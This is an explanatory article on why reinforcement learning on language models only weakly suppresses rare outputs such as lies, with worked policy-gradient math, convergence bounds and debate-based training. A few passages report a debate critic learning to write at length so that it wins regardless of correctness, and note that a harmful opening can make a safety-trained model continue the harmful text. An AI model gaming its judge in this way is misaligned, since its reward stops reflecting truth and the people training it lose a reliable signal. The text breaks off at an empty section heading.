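# Why reinforcement learning pushes only weakly against rare outputs

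## What does it mean to train a model against an output?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common and low-scoring behaviour less common. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to write by imitating text. They use it to make answers more helpful, to improve mathematics and code, and to discourage unwanted outputs, such as insults, dangerous instructions or false statements.

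Training a model against an output means giving that output a lower reward than the alternatives and letting the algorithm lower its probability. The training changes only how likely the model is to produce the output, without deleting it or adding a rule against it. How well the training works therefore depends on how the algorithm changes probabilities.

### Policies, logits and the softmax

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and running the model means picking one response at random according to those probabilities. Researchers call this distribution a policy. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But training usually rewards the response as a whole, and according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many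 implementations treat the entire response as a single action. This simplification loses little here, because the logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

Probabilities have to be positive and add up to one, which is awkward for an algorithm that works by adding and subtracting. Networks therefore compute raw scores, or logits, which can be any real number, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. With θ(a) for the logit of output a and π(a) for its probability:

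π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b)), where the sum runs over all outputs b

In a softmax policy, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Because an exponential is never zero, every output with a finite logit keeps some probability. Training can therefore make an output extremely rare but not impossible.

In a real network, all the logits depend on the same shared weights, so an update aimed at one output also changes others. Theorists often set this aside and study the tabular setting, where every output has its own independent logit. This is the only setting in which a person can do the calculations by hand. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use it in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. They acknowledge that it is limiting, but defend it as the setting where theory has produced its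 cleanest results.

### Reward and advantage

The reward for a response can come from a human rater, a model that predicts human ratings, a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or another language model acting as a judge. In each case, the policy's average reward on a prompt is the average over all possible responses, with each response's reward weighted by how often the policy produces it.

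The advantage of an output is its reward minus that average. It is positive when the output scored higher than the policy usually does on this prompt, and negative when it scored lower. The advantage therefore depends on the policy as well as the output. A correct answer worth one point has a large advantage if the model usually gets the question wrong, and almost none if the model usually gets it right.

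### The policy gradient

Training is meant to raise the average reward. The policy gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the average reward fastest. Each output contributes the direction that makes it more likely, multiplied by its advantage, and the gradient is the average of these contributions over the outputs that the policy produces.

Nobody can carry out that average exactly for a language model, since there are far too many possible responses. The algorithm samples a response instead and applies this rule:

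change in parameters = η × advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled output

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. A negative advantage flips the sign, so the step makes the sampled output less likely.

The logarithm comes from a short piece of calculus. The average reward is the sum over outputs of π(a) × r(a), where r(a) is the reward of a. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so the gradient of the average is the sum of r(a) × ∇π(a), with ∇ standing for "gradient of". That is not yet something one can estimate by sampling. But the derivative of log x is 1/x, so ∇π(a) equals π(a) × ∇log π(a), and the sum becomes

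Σ π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a)

which is an average over the policy's own outputs. Draw outputs from the policy, compute r(a) × ∇log π(a) for each, and the mean of the results estimates the gradient. The factor π(a) no longer appears in the calculation for any one sample, because it has turned into the frequency with which that sample comes up.

The rule comes from *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992), which named it REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus some reference value, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability. Williams proved that the average update never points away from higher expected reward, and that when all parameters share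 one learning rate, it equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. These results hold only for the average, so an update from a single sample can still point away from higher expected reward.

The reference value is the baseline. *Lecture 20* of Grosse and Ba's neural networks course shows why the rule needs one. Suppose a wrong answer earns 10 and a right answer earns 11. With no baseline, both rewards are positive, so sampling either answer makes that answer more likely. The effect is slightly stronger for the right answer, which therefore prevails after very many samples. If the rewards are −10 and −9 instead, every sampled answer becomes less likely, including the right one. Subtracting a baseline from the reward removes most of this noise.

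Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on which output came up. The probabilities of all outputs always sum to one, so if every output received the same push, weighted by its probability, the pushes would cancel. The usual baseline is the policy's average reward on the prompt, and the reward minus this baseline is called the advantage. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), the resulting update raises the probability of above-average outputs and lowers that of below-average ones. The algorithms that developers run on language models today, such as PPO and GRPO, build on this rule. Lambert says they differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each step.

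### Why the samples come from the model itself

The policy gradient is an average over outputs of the current policy, so the training data has to come from the current model. This is called on-policy sampling. The model answers a batch of prompts, the scoring procedure grades the answers, the algorithm updates the model, and the updated model produces the next batch. *Part 3*, the policy optimization chapter of OpenAI's Spinning Up course, warns against treating a batch like a supervised learning dataset, which stays fixed while the model changes. In on-policy training the data depends on the model, and after the first step on a batch, the quantity the algorithm minimises is no longer reliably connected to performance.

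A developer who wants to train against lies might prefer to train on a collected file of them. This is mathematically valid if the developer multiplies each sample's contribution by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under whatever process produced it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that for whole responses this ratio can explode or shrink exponentially with the length of the text, so practical algorithms use modified versions. The correction also undermines the purpose of the file, because a lie that is common in the file but rare under the current policy has a tiny ratio and counts for about as much as it would have under on-policy sampling.

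Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised learning in that the reward scores only the answer the model gave. It doesn't show what a better answer would have been, or what any other answer would have scored. The algorithm therefore gets information about the reward for lying only from lies the model produced.

### One update by hand

Suppose a model has one prompt and two possible outputs. A customer asks whether a company encrypts its backups, and the company does not. The honest answer is "no" and the lie is "yes". Here "lie" is only a label for the bad output, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on intent. Let p be the probability that the model produces the lie, so the honest answer has probability 1 − p. Let Δ, the reward gap, be the honest answer's expected reward minus the lie's. Each output has its own logit.

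The lie earns Δ less reward than the honest answer, and the policy lies in a fraction p of its answers, so the average reward is pΔ below the honest answer's reward. The honest answer therefore has an advantage of pΔ, and the lie has an advantage of −(1 − p)Δ.

Raising the lie's logit increases the log-probability of the lie at rate 1 − p and decreases the log-probability of the honest answer at rate p. Raising the honest answer's logit has the opposite effects at the same rates. Williams worked through essentially this case in 1992, for a network unit that outputs either 1 or 0, and found that the gradient of the output's log-probability is the output minus the probability of a 1.

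For example, suppose the honest answer gets a reward of 1 and the lie gets 0, so Δ = 1, with p = 0.2 and η = 0.5. The average reward is then 0.8.

Suppose the model produces the lie. Its advantage is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.8. The lie's logit changes by 0.5 × (−0.8) × 0.8 = −0.32, and the honest answer's logit rises by the same amount. Putting the new logits through the softmax gives p ≈ 0.116.

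Suppose instead that the model produces the honest answer. Its advantage is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the gradient with respect to its logit is also 0.2. The honest answer's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, the lie's logit falls by 0.02, and p ends at about 0.194.

| Output sampled | How often | Advantage | Change in the lie's logit | p after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 20% | −0.8 | −0.32 | 0.116 |
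| Honest answer | 80% | +0.2 | −0.02 | 0.194 |

The lie becomes less likely whichever output is drawn, but the update after a lie is sixteen times as large. Averaged over many draws from this starting point, the lie's logit falls by 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.08 per update. Four fifths of that drop comes from the draws that are lies, which make up one fifth of all draws.

The baseline changes how much of the downward pressure on the lie comes from sampling each answer, but not the total. Without a baseline, sampling the lie has no effect, because its reward is zero. Sampling the honest answer now lowers the lie's logit by 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, and this happens 80% of the time, so the average decrease is again 0.08. The common description of this kind of training, that the model lies and the algorithm penalises it, therefore fits only the version with a baseline. Without one, all the pressure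 comes from rewarding honesty.

In practice, the algorithm samples a group of G responses per prompt and averages their updates, as in the estimator from *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026). Averaging reduces the noise without changing the expected step.

### Debate as a training game

The example assumed that the lie gets a lower reward, but on hard questions a human judge may be unable to tell a true answer from a false one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to get the reward from a game. Two models receive the same question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge then picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, lies lose more often than honest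 answers do, Δ is positive, and reinforcement learning on wins and losses should push the models towards honesty, or at least towards an approximate equilibrium of the game. Debate here is a training method, so after training a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the argument. One worry, stated in the 2026 LessWrong post *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, is that the reward goes to whatever persuades the judge, and a strong model may find ways to persuade a weak judge that have nothing to do with truth.

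Both the hope and the worry have some experimental support. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solution, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than without one, and the peak share of correct answers was about two percentage points higher. But in early runs with no word limit on the critiques, the critic learned to write at length and won on almost all prompts. When a critic wins against right and wrong solutions alike, both get nearly the same reward, which gives the writer little training signal to prefer right solutions.

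But suppose the game works, and every lie earns less than the honest answer. Then p falls in the two-output example. At p = 0.2, lies made up a fifth of the draws and supplied most of the push against lying. Later in training they might be one draw in a thousand, then one in a million, while Δ stays just as large. How strong is the pressure against lying once lies are that rare?

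## Why does the expected update shrink as the output becomes rarer?

The pressure against a lie weakens roughly in proportion to the lie's probability. On average, one update changes an output's logit by the learning rate times the output's probability times its advantage. A lie that the model tells once in a million answers therefore gets about a thousandth of the push it got when the model told it once in a thousand, even though Δ is the same. This also rules out some remedies, such as averaging over more samples, which leaves the expected update unchanged.

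### The gradient for a single logit

Suppose training raises the logit of output a by a tiny amount and leaves the other logits alone. In the softmax, exp(θ(a)) grows, and so does the total in the denominator. The probability of a rises at rate π(a) × (1 − π(a)), and every other output b loses probability at rate π(a) × π(b). Both rates contain the factor π(a), so a small change to the logit of a one-in-a-million output moves almost no probability.

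To get the effect on average reward, multiply a's gain by its reward and subtract each loss times the reward of the output that suffers it:

π(a) × (1 − π(a)) × r(a) − Σ π(a) × π(b) × r(b), where the sum runs over all outputs except a

Every term contains π(a). Taking it out leaves r(a) minus the policy's average reward, which is the advantage of a. So

expected change in θ(a) = η × π(a) × advantage of a

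Mei and colleagues derive this formula for the case of a single prompt and build their convergence results on it.

The factor π(a) comes from the objective. Policy gradient methods maximise average reward, and a lie with probability p and reward gap Δ lowers the average by only pΔ. A larger group of responses per prompt therefore gives no extra push on average. People often explain the factor by saying that the model rarely samples a rare output. That is true of sampled training, but the derivation above uses no sampling, and Mei and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows the exact gradient.

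### How fast the lie's probability falls

In the two-output example, the lie's advantage is −(1 − p)Δ, so its logit falls by ηΔp(1 − p) per update on average, and the honest answer's logit rises by the same amount. The difference between the two logits is the lie's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It falls by

2ηΔp(1 − p)

per update. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, reaches the same rate for a continuous-time version of the algorithm.

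A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. For small steps, p itself therefore falls by about

2ηΔp²(1 − p)²

per update. With Δ = 1 and η = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the numbers are:

| p | Average fall in log-odds per update | Average fall in p | Fall as a share of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 8.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.000098 | 0.98% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.01% |

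From the top row to the bottom row, p shrinks by a factor of 1,000, and the fall in p shrinks by a factor of about 810,000.

Of the two factors of p in that formula, only the one from the gradient slows the suppression of rare outputs, because it makes the fall in log-odds shrink as p does. The other comes from the softmax, which converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability. With that factor alone, the log-odds could fall by a steady 0.09 per update, and p would drop tenfold about every 26 updates, however small it already was.

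*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) isolates this extra factor by comparing policy gradient with the replicator dynamics, a model of how strategies spread through a population. In the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share changes at a rate equal to the share times the strategy's payoff advantage. Softmax policy gradient has a further factor of π(a). The paper's alternative algorithm, NeuRD, skips the softmax when it computes the gradient, so its average update to a logit is the learning rate times the advantage. In the two-output example, the lie's log-odds would fall by ηΔ per update at any p. The slowdown therefore comes from softmax policy gradient, and a different learning rule can in principle avoid it.

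The product p(1 − p) is also small when p is close to 1. A model that nearly always lies is slow to become honest, because its honest answers are now rare. Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022), in *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, prove a consequence for two outputs that start out equally likely. After n exact updates in favour of one output, the algorithm needs at least n updates with the rewards swapped to make them equally likely again. If a lie and an honest answer start out equally likely, and a judge rewards the lie for 1,000 updates before a better judge reverses the rewards, the model needs at least 1,000 more updates to return to where it started.

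### Large corrections, seldom made

The expected update differs from the update that follows an actual lie, which can be large even when lies are rare. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) shows that when the model samples an output that had probability P, that output's logit changes by η × (1 − P) × advantage, where η is the learning rate. The factor 1 − P is close to its maximum when the output is rare. The paper also shows that, for a given advantage, the total update across all logits is largest when the model produces a nearly impossible output while another output is nearly certain, as when a mostly honest model tells a rare lie.

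The expected update shrinks because the model samples the lie less often, even though the correction for each sampled lie grows slightly. In the example with 2ηΔ = 1, a sampled lie lowers the lie's log-odds by (1 − p)², which is 0.81 at p = 0.1 and 0.9998 at p = 0.0001. But only a fraction p of the model's answers are lies, and each honest answer lowers the lie's log-odds by only p², which is one hundred-millionth at p = 0.0001. Over 10,000 draws at that probability, the policy gets one substantial correction on average and almost nothing from the honest answers.

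Without a baseline, all the pressure against the rare output comes from updates on honest answers. The policy then gets frequent tiny corrections instead of a rare large one, with the same average.

Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, explain why policy gradient doesn't compensate for an output's rarity. An estimate from samples has to divide by the output's probability, since common outputs would otherwise count too often. But the derivative of a softmax probability contains that same probability as a factor, so the two cancel. The sampled form of NeuRD keeps the division. At p = 0.0001, it would multiply the update after a lie by 10,000, which restores the average push but makes training much noisier. Morrill and colleagues tried different strengths of this correction on two small control tasks. In one,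 a game of catching a falling ball, the version with the full correction was clearly less reliable, and the version closest to ordinary policy gradient did about as well as policy gradient itself.

### Pressure from other answers

Real prompts have many possible wrong answers, and training against the common ones also affects the rare ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training directly lowers the probability of a low-reward response only if the model samples it. Otherwise, the probability can fall only indirectly, either because other responses gain probability and the total must stay at one, or because the model generalises from similar responses.

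In the tabular setting, where generalisation plays no part, a lemma in Lattimore's *Diffusion Analysis* makes this exact. Call the honest answer output 1, and let Δ(a) be the reward gap of a bad output a. The regret R is the difference between the honest answer's reward and the policy's average reward, so it measures how much all the remaining errors together cost. The honest answer's advantage is R, and its logit rises by ηπ(1)R on average. The bad output's advantage is R − Δ(a), and its logit changes by ηπ(a)(R − Δ(a)). Subtracting gives the growth of the honest answer's lead, the difference between the two logits:

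η × [π(a)Δ(a) + (π(1) − π(a))R]

The term π(a)Δ(a) is the direct pressure on the bad output. It shrinks toward zero as the output becomes rarer because it is proportional to the output's own probability. The term (π(1) − π(a))R is the indirect pressure, which depends mainly on how often the model gives the honest answer and how much reward it still loses to errors of every kind. With only two outputs, R is pΔ, and the formula reduces to the 2ηΔp(1 − p) found above.

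Lattimore proves the lemma for the continuous-time version, in which noise also moves the logits at random. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) obtains the same average for the ordinary algorithm, which draws one sample at a time.

The table below tracks a lie through three stages of training, with its probability fixed at 0.0001 so that the stages are comparable. Every wrong answer has a reward gap of 1, and the pressures are in units of η.

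| Honest answer | Other errors | Direct pressure on the lie | Indirect pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2999 | 0.0001 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

At the first stage, the indirect pressure is about 2,100 times the direct pressure. The model still makes many mistakes, so an honest answer scores well above average and its logit rises quickly. Every other answer becomes less likely relative to it, including lies the model has never told. As the common errors disappear, the average reward approaches the honest answer's reward, so the honest answer's advantage approaches zero. By the last stage, the model rarely errs, and the lie has lost nearly all of its indirect pressure, leaving it with little more than its own tiny direct pressure.

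Even at the early stages, the indirect pressure is less dependable than the formula suggests, because the formula describes the honest answer's lead over the lie, not the lie's probability. The continuous-time equation of Hennes and colleagues gives the probability itself, which can rise even while that lead grows. Suppose that the honest answer has probability 0.3, one common error has 0.6999, and the rare lie has 0.0001. Training lowers the common error's probability, which raises the probability of both other answers. With η = 0.5, the honest answer's probability grows by about 15% per update at first, and the rare lie's grows by about 4%.

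The indirect term can also be negative if the bad output is more likely than the honest answer. If the regret is large enough, the honest answer then falls further behind. Mei and colleagues give an example with three outputs worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If their starting probabilities are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, the average reward is 0.149, and both good outputs have large advantages. But the second-best output is five times as common as the best, so its logit rises by about 0.038η in the first update, against 0.0085η for the best. The policy moves toward the second-best output and takes more than 7,000 updates to leave it. If the best output starts at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. The factor π(a) thus shrinks the updates to rare good outputs as well as rare bad ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and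 Reward-Weighted Data* that on-policy training can stay near worse outputs for a long time when the best one starts out rare.

Low average reward can also weaken the direct correction of a bad output, because the output's advantage is close to zero when the rest of the policy does just as badly. Hennes and colleagues show this in matching pennies, where the learning player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. They add a third option, which forfeits the round. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the learning player almost always plays heads, so it then loses almost every round, and forfeiting is hardly worse than its average. Because forfeiting now has both a low probability and an advantage close to zero, its logit falls very slowly, even though it is never a good move.

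### Lies that need an unlikely opening

So far each response has counted as a single action, but some lies come up only after an unusual beginning. In Zhao and colleagues' formal description, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward arrives at the end.

The general form of Mei and colleagues' formula covers this case. It has one more factor, the state visitation, which measures how often the policy gets to a given state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), to which Mei and colleagues credit the formula, defines visitation with a discount for later steps, but training for language models often leaves the discount out. The factor is then simply the probability of reaching that point in the text, including the chance that training draws the prompt at all:

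expected change in the logit of token a in state s = η × probability of reaching s × π(a given s) × advantage of a in s

In the earlier example of the customer who asks about encrypted backups, suppose the model opens with "As our security page explains" in one answer out of 1,000 and lies in half of those answers. For simplicity, assume that a single token decides between the lie and the truth, the reward gap is 1, and training always uses this prompt. At the deciding token, the lie has probability 0.5 and advantage −0.5. If every answer began this way, the lie's logit would fall by 0.25η per update on average. Because only one in 1,000 does, it falls by 0.00025η. If the model lied after the opening only 1% of the time, the logit would fall by only about 0.00001η, because the expected update shrinks both when the opening is rare and when the lie is rare after it.

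The product of the two probabilities is the probability of the whole lie, so this agrees with the earlier result for complete responses. Looking at individual tokens also shows that lying can be common in a particular context and still get almost no correction, as in the case where the model lies half the time. The logit of the opening also falls slowly, by about 0.0005η per update. Anyone who can make the model start from that opening will get the lie in about half of the answers. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a similar weakness with a different cause, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens and a model that starts from a harmful opening tends to continue it.

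The problem gets much worse when the output depends on a long, specific opening. If a lie comes up only after six particular tokens, each with a 10% chance, the model reaches that point in one of every million answers on average. Laroche and Tachet des Combes find that the slow reversal described earlier compounds in the same way, both as the number of consecutive decisions grows and as visits to the state become rarer.

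In their proof for problems with many states, Mei and colleagues rule out the extreme case by assuming that training starts from every state with positive probability. They show what can go wrong without this assumption using a set of separate one-step problems, which resemble separate prompts. If training never starts from one of these problems, the gradient for its logits is exactly zero, and the policy for that problem does not change.

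### What the tabular setting leaves out

Taken literally, that result means training has no effect on prompts outside the training set. But language models do carry over what they learn to new prompts, because all their outputs depend on the same weights. To deal with this, Li splits the gradient into two parts. One is the change the algorithm tries to make to each logit, which the formulas above describe. The other depends on the network's architecture and determines how a change in the weights moves all the logits together.

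The second part can help or hurt. Penalising "yes, we encrypt your backups" may also lower the probability of "yes, your backups are encrypted", even if the model never produced that sentence in training. But a rare lie may share most of its wording with good honest answers, and rewarding those could raise the lie's probability. We need the experiments on trained models to tell which effect is larger.

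The expected update depends on regret even when outputs share weights, so the same limit applies to a neural network as to a table. No output's advantage can exceed the regret R, and the advantages sum to zero when weighted by probability. The expected update on a prompt is therefore at most 2ηR times the largest gradient of any response's log-probability. Errors on other prompts can still push against a rare lie, but only while the model keeps making those errors.

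## How long does it take to make an output very rare?

Under plain policy gradient, the time it takes to make a lie rare is inversely proportional to the lie's target probability. Once the model lies in only one answer in 100, each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. A short calculation shows this for two outputs, and several groups have proved the same rate for more than two. They also proved that training takes far longer in some cases, mostly because the honest answer becomes rare during training.

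### Solving the two-output equation

In the two-output example, p falls by about 2ηΔp²(1 − p)² per update. When p is small, (1 − p)² is close to one, which leaves 2ηΔp². The equation becomes simple in terms of 1/p, the average number of answers per lie. When p falls by a small amount, 1/p rises by 1/p² times that amount. The two factors of p² cancel, so 1/p rises by the same 2ηΔ at every update. After t updates from a starting probability p₀,

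1/p = 1/p₀ + 2ηΔt

The elimination time, which is the training needed to bring p below a threshold ε, is therefore about

(1/ε − 1/p₀) / (2ηΔ)

Reducing an output's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes (1,000 − 100)/(2ηΔ) = 450/(ηΔ) updates, so it is convenient to measure time in units of 1/(ηΔ) updates. The table below uses the exact solution, which keeps the factor (1 − p)² and differs little from the short formula. The last two columns assume η = 0.05, Δ = 1 and one sampled answer per update.

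| Fall in p | Time units | Updates | Lies told on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 47 | 950 | 25 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 452 | 9,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4,502 | 90,000 | 23 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 45,002 | 900,000 | 23 |

The number of lies hardly changes from row to row, but the wait between them grows as lies become rarer. At this learning rate, each sampled lie lowers the lie's log-odds by about 0.1, so it takes about 23 lies to make the lie ten times rarer, however rare it already is.

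The formula also gives the reward that the model still loses by lying. After long training, p is about 1/(2ηΔt), so the loss pΔ is about 1/(2ηt), which does not depend on the reward gap Δ. A lie with a smaller gap loses less reward each time, but training pushes against it more weakly, so it stays proportionally more common. Suppose that p starts at 0.5 and training continues until 2ηt = 10,000. A lie with a gap of 1 is then down to about 1 in 10,000, while a lie with a gap of 0.01 is still at about 1 in 90. Each loses about 0.0001 of reward per answer on average, so a developer who watches only the average reward cannot tell the two cases apart.

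Other errors shorten the wait, but they help less as they become rarer themselves. Suppose the model has one common error, at 1 in 100, and one rare lie, at 1 in 100,000, both with a gap of 1. By Lattimore's formula for the honest answer's lead, the common error gets about equal direct and indirect pressure, while the lie gets almost only indirect pressure, so the lie's log-probability falls half as fast. When the common error has become 100 times rarer, the lie has become only ten times rarer. This takes about 4,950 time units, compared with 450,000 if the lie were the only error. But the next factor of ten takes about 495,000, which is 100 times longer than the first, rather than the ten times longer it would be if the lie were the only error.

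### Upper and lower bounds with exact gradients

Mei and colleagues prove that regret falls as 1/t with any number of outputs. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one output is best, and that the algorithm knows the exact gradient. With η = 2/5, the regret R after t updates is at most

5/(c²t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point in training. If all K outputs start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K, and the bound becomes 5K²/t.

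The proof first shows that, because the gradient changes smoothly, each update raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the gradient's squared length. That length is at least R times the probability of the best output, so each update cuts R by at least c²R²/5. A quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own square falls as 1/t, as p did above. The proof requires c to be above zero, which follows from an earlier theorem that the best output's probability eventually approaches one.

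Mei and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any learning rate up to 1 and large enough t, the regret R is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best outputs. This is because the gradient's length is at most √2 × R/Δ, so no update can cut R by more than a fixed multiple of R². The lower bound applies to plain policy gradient, and methods such as entropy regularisation and natural gradients can converge faster.

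Both bounds shrink in proportion to 1/t, but their constants differ. For two outputs that start equally likely, with η = 2/5 and Δ = 1, the formula for the remaining loss gives about 1.25/t, while the upper bound is 20/t and the lower bound is about 0.17/t. Mei and colleagues leave closing this gap as an open problem.

Regret is the total expected reward lost to all errors, so the upper bound also limits each lie. A lie with gap Δ can't have a probability above R/Δ. The lower bound applies only to the total, so it doesn't by itself prevent one particular lie from disappearing sooner.

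### When the honest answer becomes rare

The upper bound is weak if c is small. For example, if the honest answer's probability ever falls to 0.001, the bound rises to 5,000,000/t.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that training can be extremely slow when the policy makes a series of decisions. They construct a problem with at most three actions in each state and give the algorithm favourable conditions: exact gradients, equal initial probabilities for all actions, and an equal chance of starting in each state. Even so, the number of updates needed for moderate accuracy is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards matter.

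The main states in the construction form a chain. Learning the right action in one state takes at least roughly the time needed two states earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If an early state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least roughly 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

Learning is slow when a good action has become rare. Rewards arrive late in this problem, so the right action in one state can have a negative advantage until the policy has learned what to do in other states. Meanwhile, training lowers that action's probability. By the time its advantage turns positive, the action is so rare that its expected updates are tiny. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the weakness of the earlier upper bound to the factor 1/c, which can become enormous in problems with many states and long delays.

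They designed this problem to be hard, so it does not predict how long a language model would take. But a milder form of the same obstacle arises with a single prompt, which theorists study as a bandit problem, where a learner chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some bandit problems the expected regret stays near its starting level for a time inversely proportional to the best option's initial probability. If the best option is an honest answer that starts out ten times rarer, the model can spend ten times as long giving a worse one.

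Their simulations with ten options show such plateaus when the best option starts at 2% or 3%. Subtracting the average past reward as a baseline made performance worse in these runs. The policy mostly chose one mediocre option, so the baseline settled near that option's reward. When the policy sampled the best option, the reward was only slightly above the baseline, so the best option's logit rose less than it would have without a baseline.

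### Training on sampled outputs

The 2023 paper shows that the 1/t rate can still hold with noisy, sampled updates if the learning rate is small enough, because the noise shrinks along with the gradient. When one output has nearly all the probability, most samples are of that output, and each one changes the logits very little. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to reduce its learning rate over time.

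The same paper concludes that no output's probability falls faster than about 1/t, so the policy samples every output infinitely often. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a lie whose probability falls only this fast keeps appearing, at longer and longer intervals.

Researchers usually state results for sampled training in terms of cumulative regret, the total reward lost to errors over the whole run. If R falls as 1/t, cumulative regret grows as the logarithm of t, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount of regret. The 2023 paper claims logarithmic growth. But Lattimore's *Lyapunov Analysis* notes that later researchers found a small problem in the argument, and that the corrected version probably gives a power of the logarithm instead.

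#### Convergence at any learning rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Small Steps No More*, remove the restriction to small learning rates. They prove that, with probability one, the policy converges to the best output at any constant learning rate. The theorem assumes a finite number of outputs with independent logits, bounded rewards, and no two outputs with the same average reward.

The proof first shows that the policy can't sample a single output forever. Sampling a near-certain output barely changes its logit, so its probability approaches one too slowly to stop other outputs from being sampled. At least two outputs must therefore be sampled infinitely often. The worst of these has a reward below the policy's average, so its logit keeps falling, and this decline eventually outweighs the noise. The argument then repeats for the next worst, until only the best output remains. One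 benefit of the slow decline of rare outputs is that an honest answer that has become rare will eventually come back.

Training can take a very long time to converge on the best output. The paper's experiments used four outputs with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and included ten runs of a million steps at each learning rate. At learning rates of 1 and 10, every run converged quickly. At the end of training, one of the ten runs at a learning rate of 100 was still far from the best output, as were three of the ten at 1,000.

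Successful runs at high learning rates, however, made errors far rarer. Regret was around e⁻¹⁴ at a learning rate of 1 and reached e⁻²⁰⁰ at 1,000. This is far below the 1/(2ηt) given by the two-output formula, which assumes small steps. With η = 1,000, sampling an error once can lower its log-odds by hundreds. A higher learning rate therefore suppresses bad outputs faster when training goes well, but raises the risk that training gets stuck on one of them.

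#### The threshold for two outputs

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient Really Succeed for Bandits?*, locate this risk precisely for two outputs that start out equally likely. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the learning rate is slightly below the gap Δ, the expected cumulative regret over T samples is at most

log(1 + 4ηΔT)/(2η)

plus a constant. This agrees with the two-output formula, since adding up a loss of 1/(2ηt) per sample also gives a logarithm divided by 2η. With η = 0.05 and Δ = 0.5, the bound allows about 250 lies on average in the first million answers, and only about 50 more in the next nine million.

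Above the threshold, cumulative regret can grow much faster. Suppose a judge scores the honest answer either +1 or −1, averaging 0.1, and always scores the lie 0. The algorithm uses no baseline, so the policy changes only when the model gives the honest answer. A series of early −1 scores can make that answer so rare that the model never gives it again during the run. With η = 0.2, twice the gap, this happens often enough that cumulative regret grows at least about as fast as the square root of T.

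Baudry and colleagues reach these results by splitting the regret into two parts. The first comes mainly from the slow decline of lies after the honest answer has taken over, and it grows only logarithmically at any constant learning rate. The second comes from runs in which the honest answer has not taken over, and it depends heavily on the learning rate. To choose a safe constant learning rate, a developer would need to know at least a lower limit for the gap.

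#### More than two outputs

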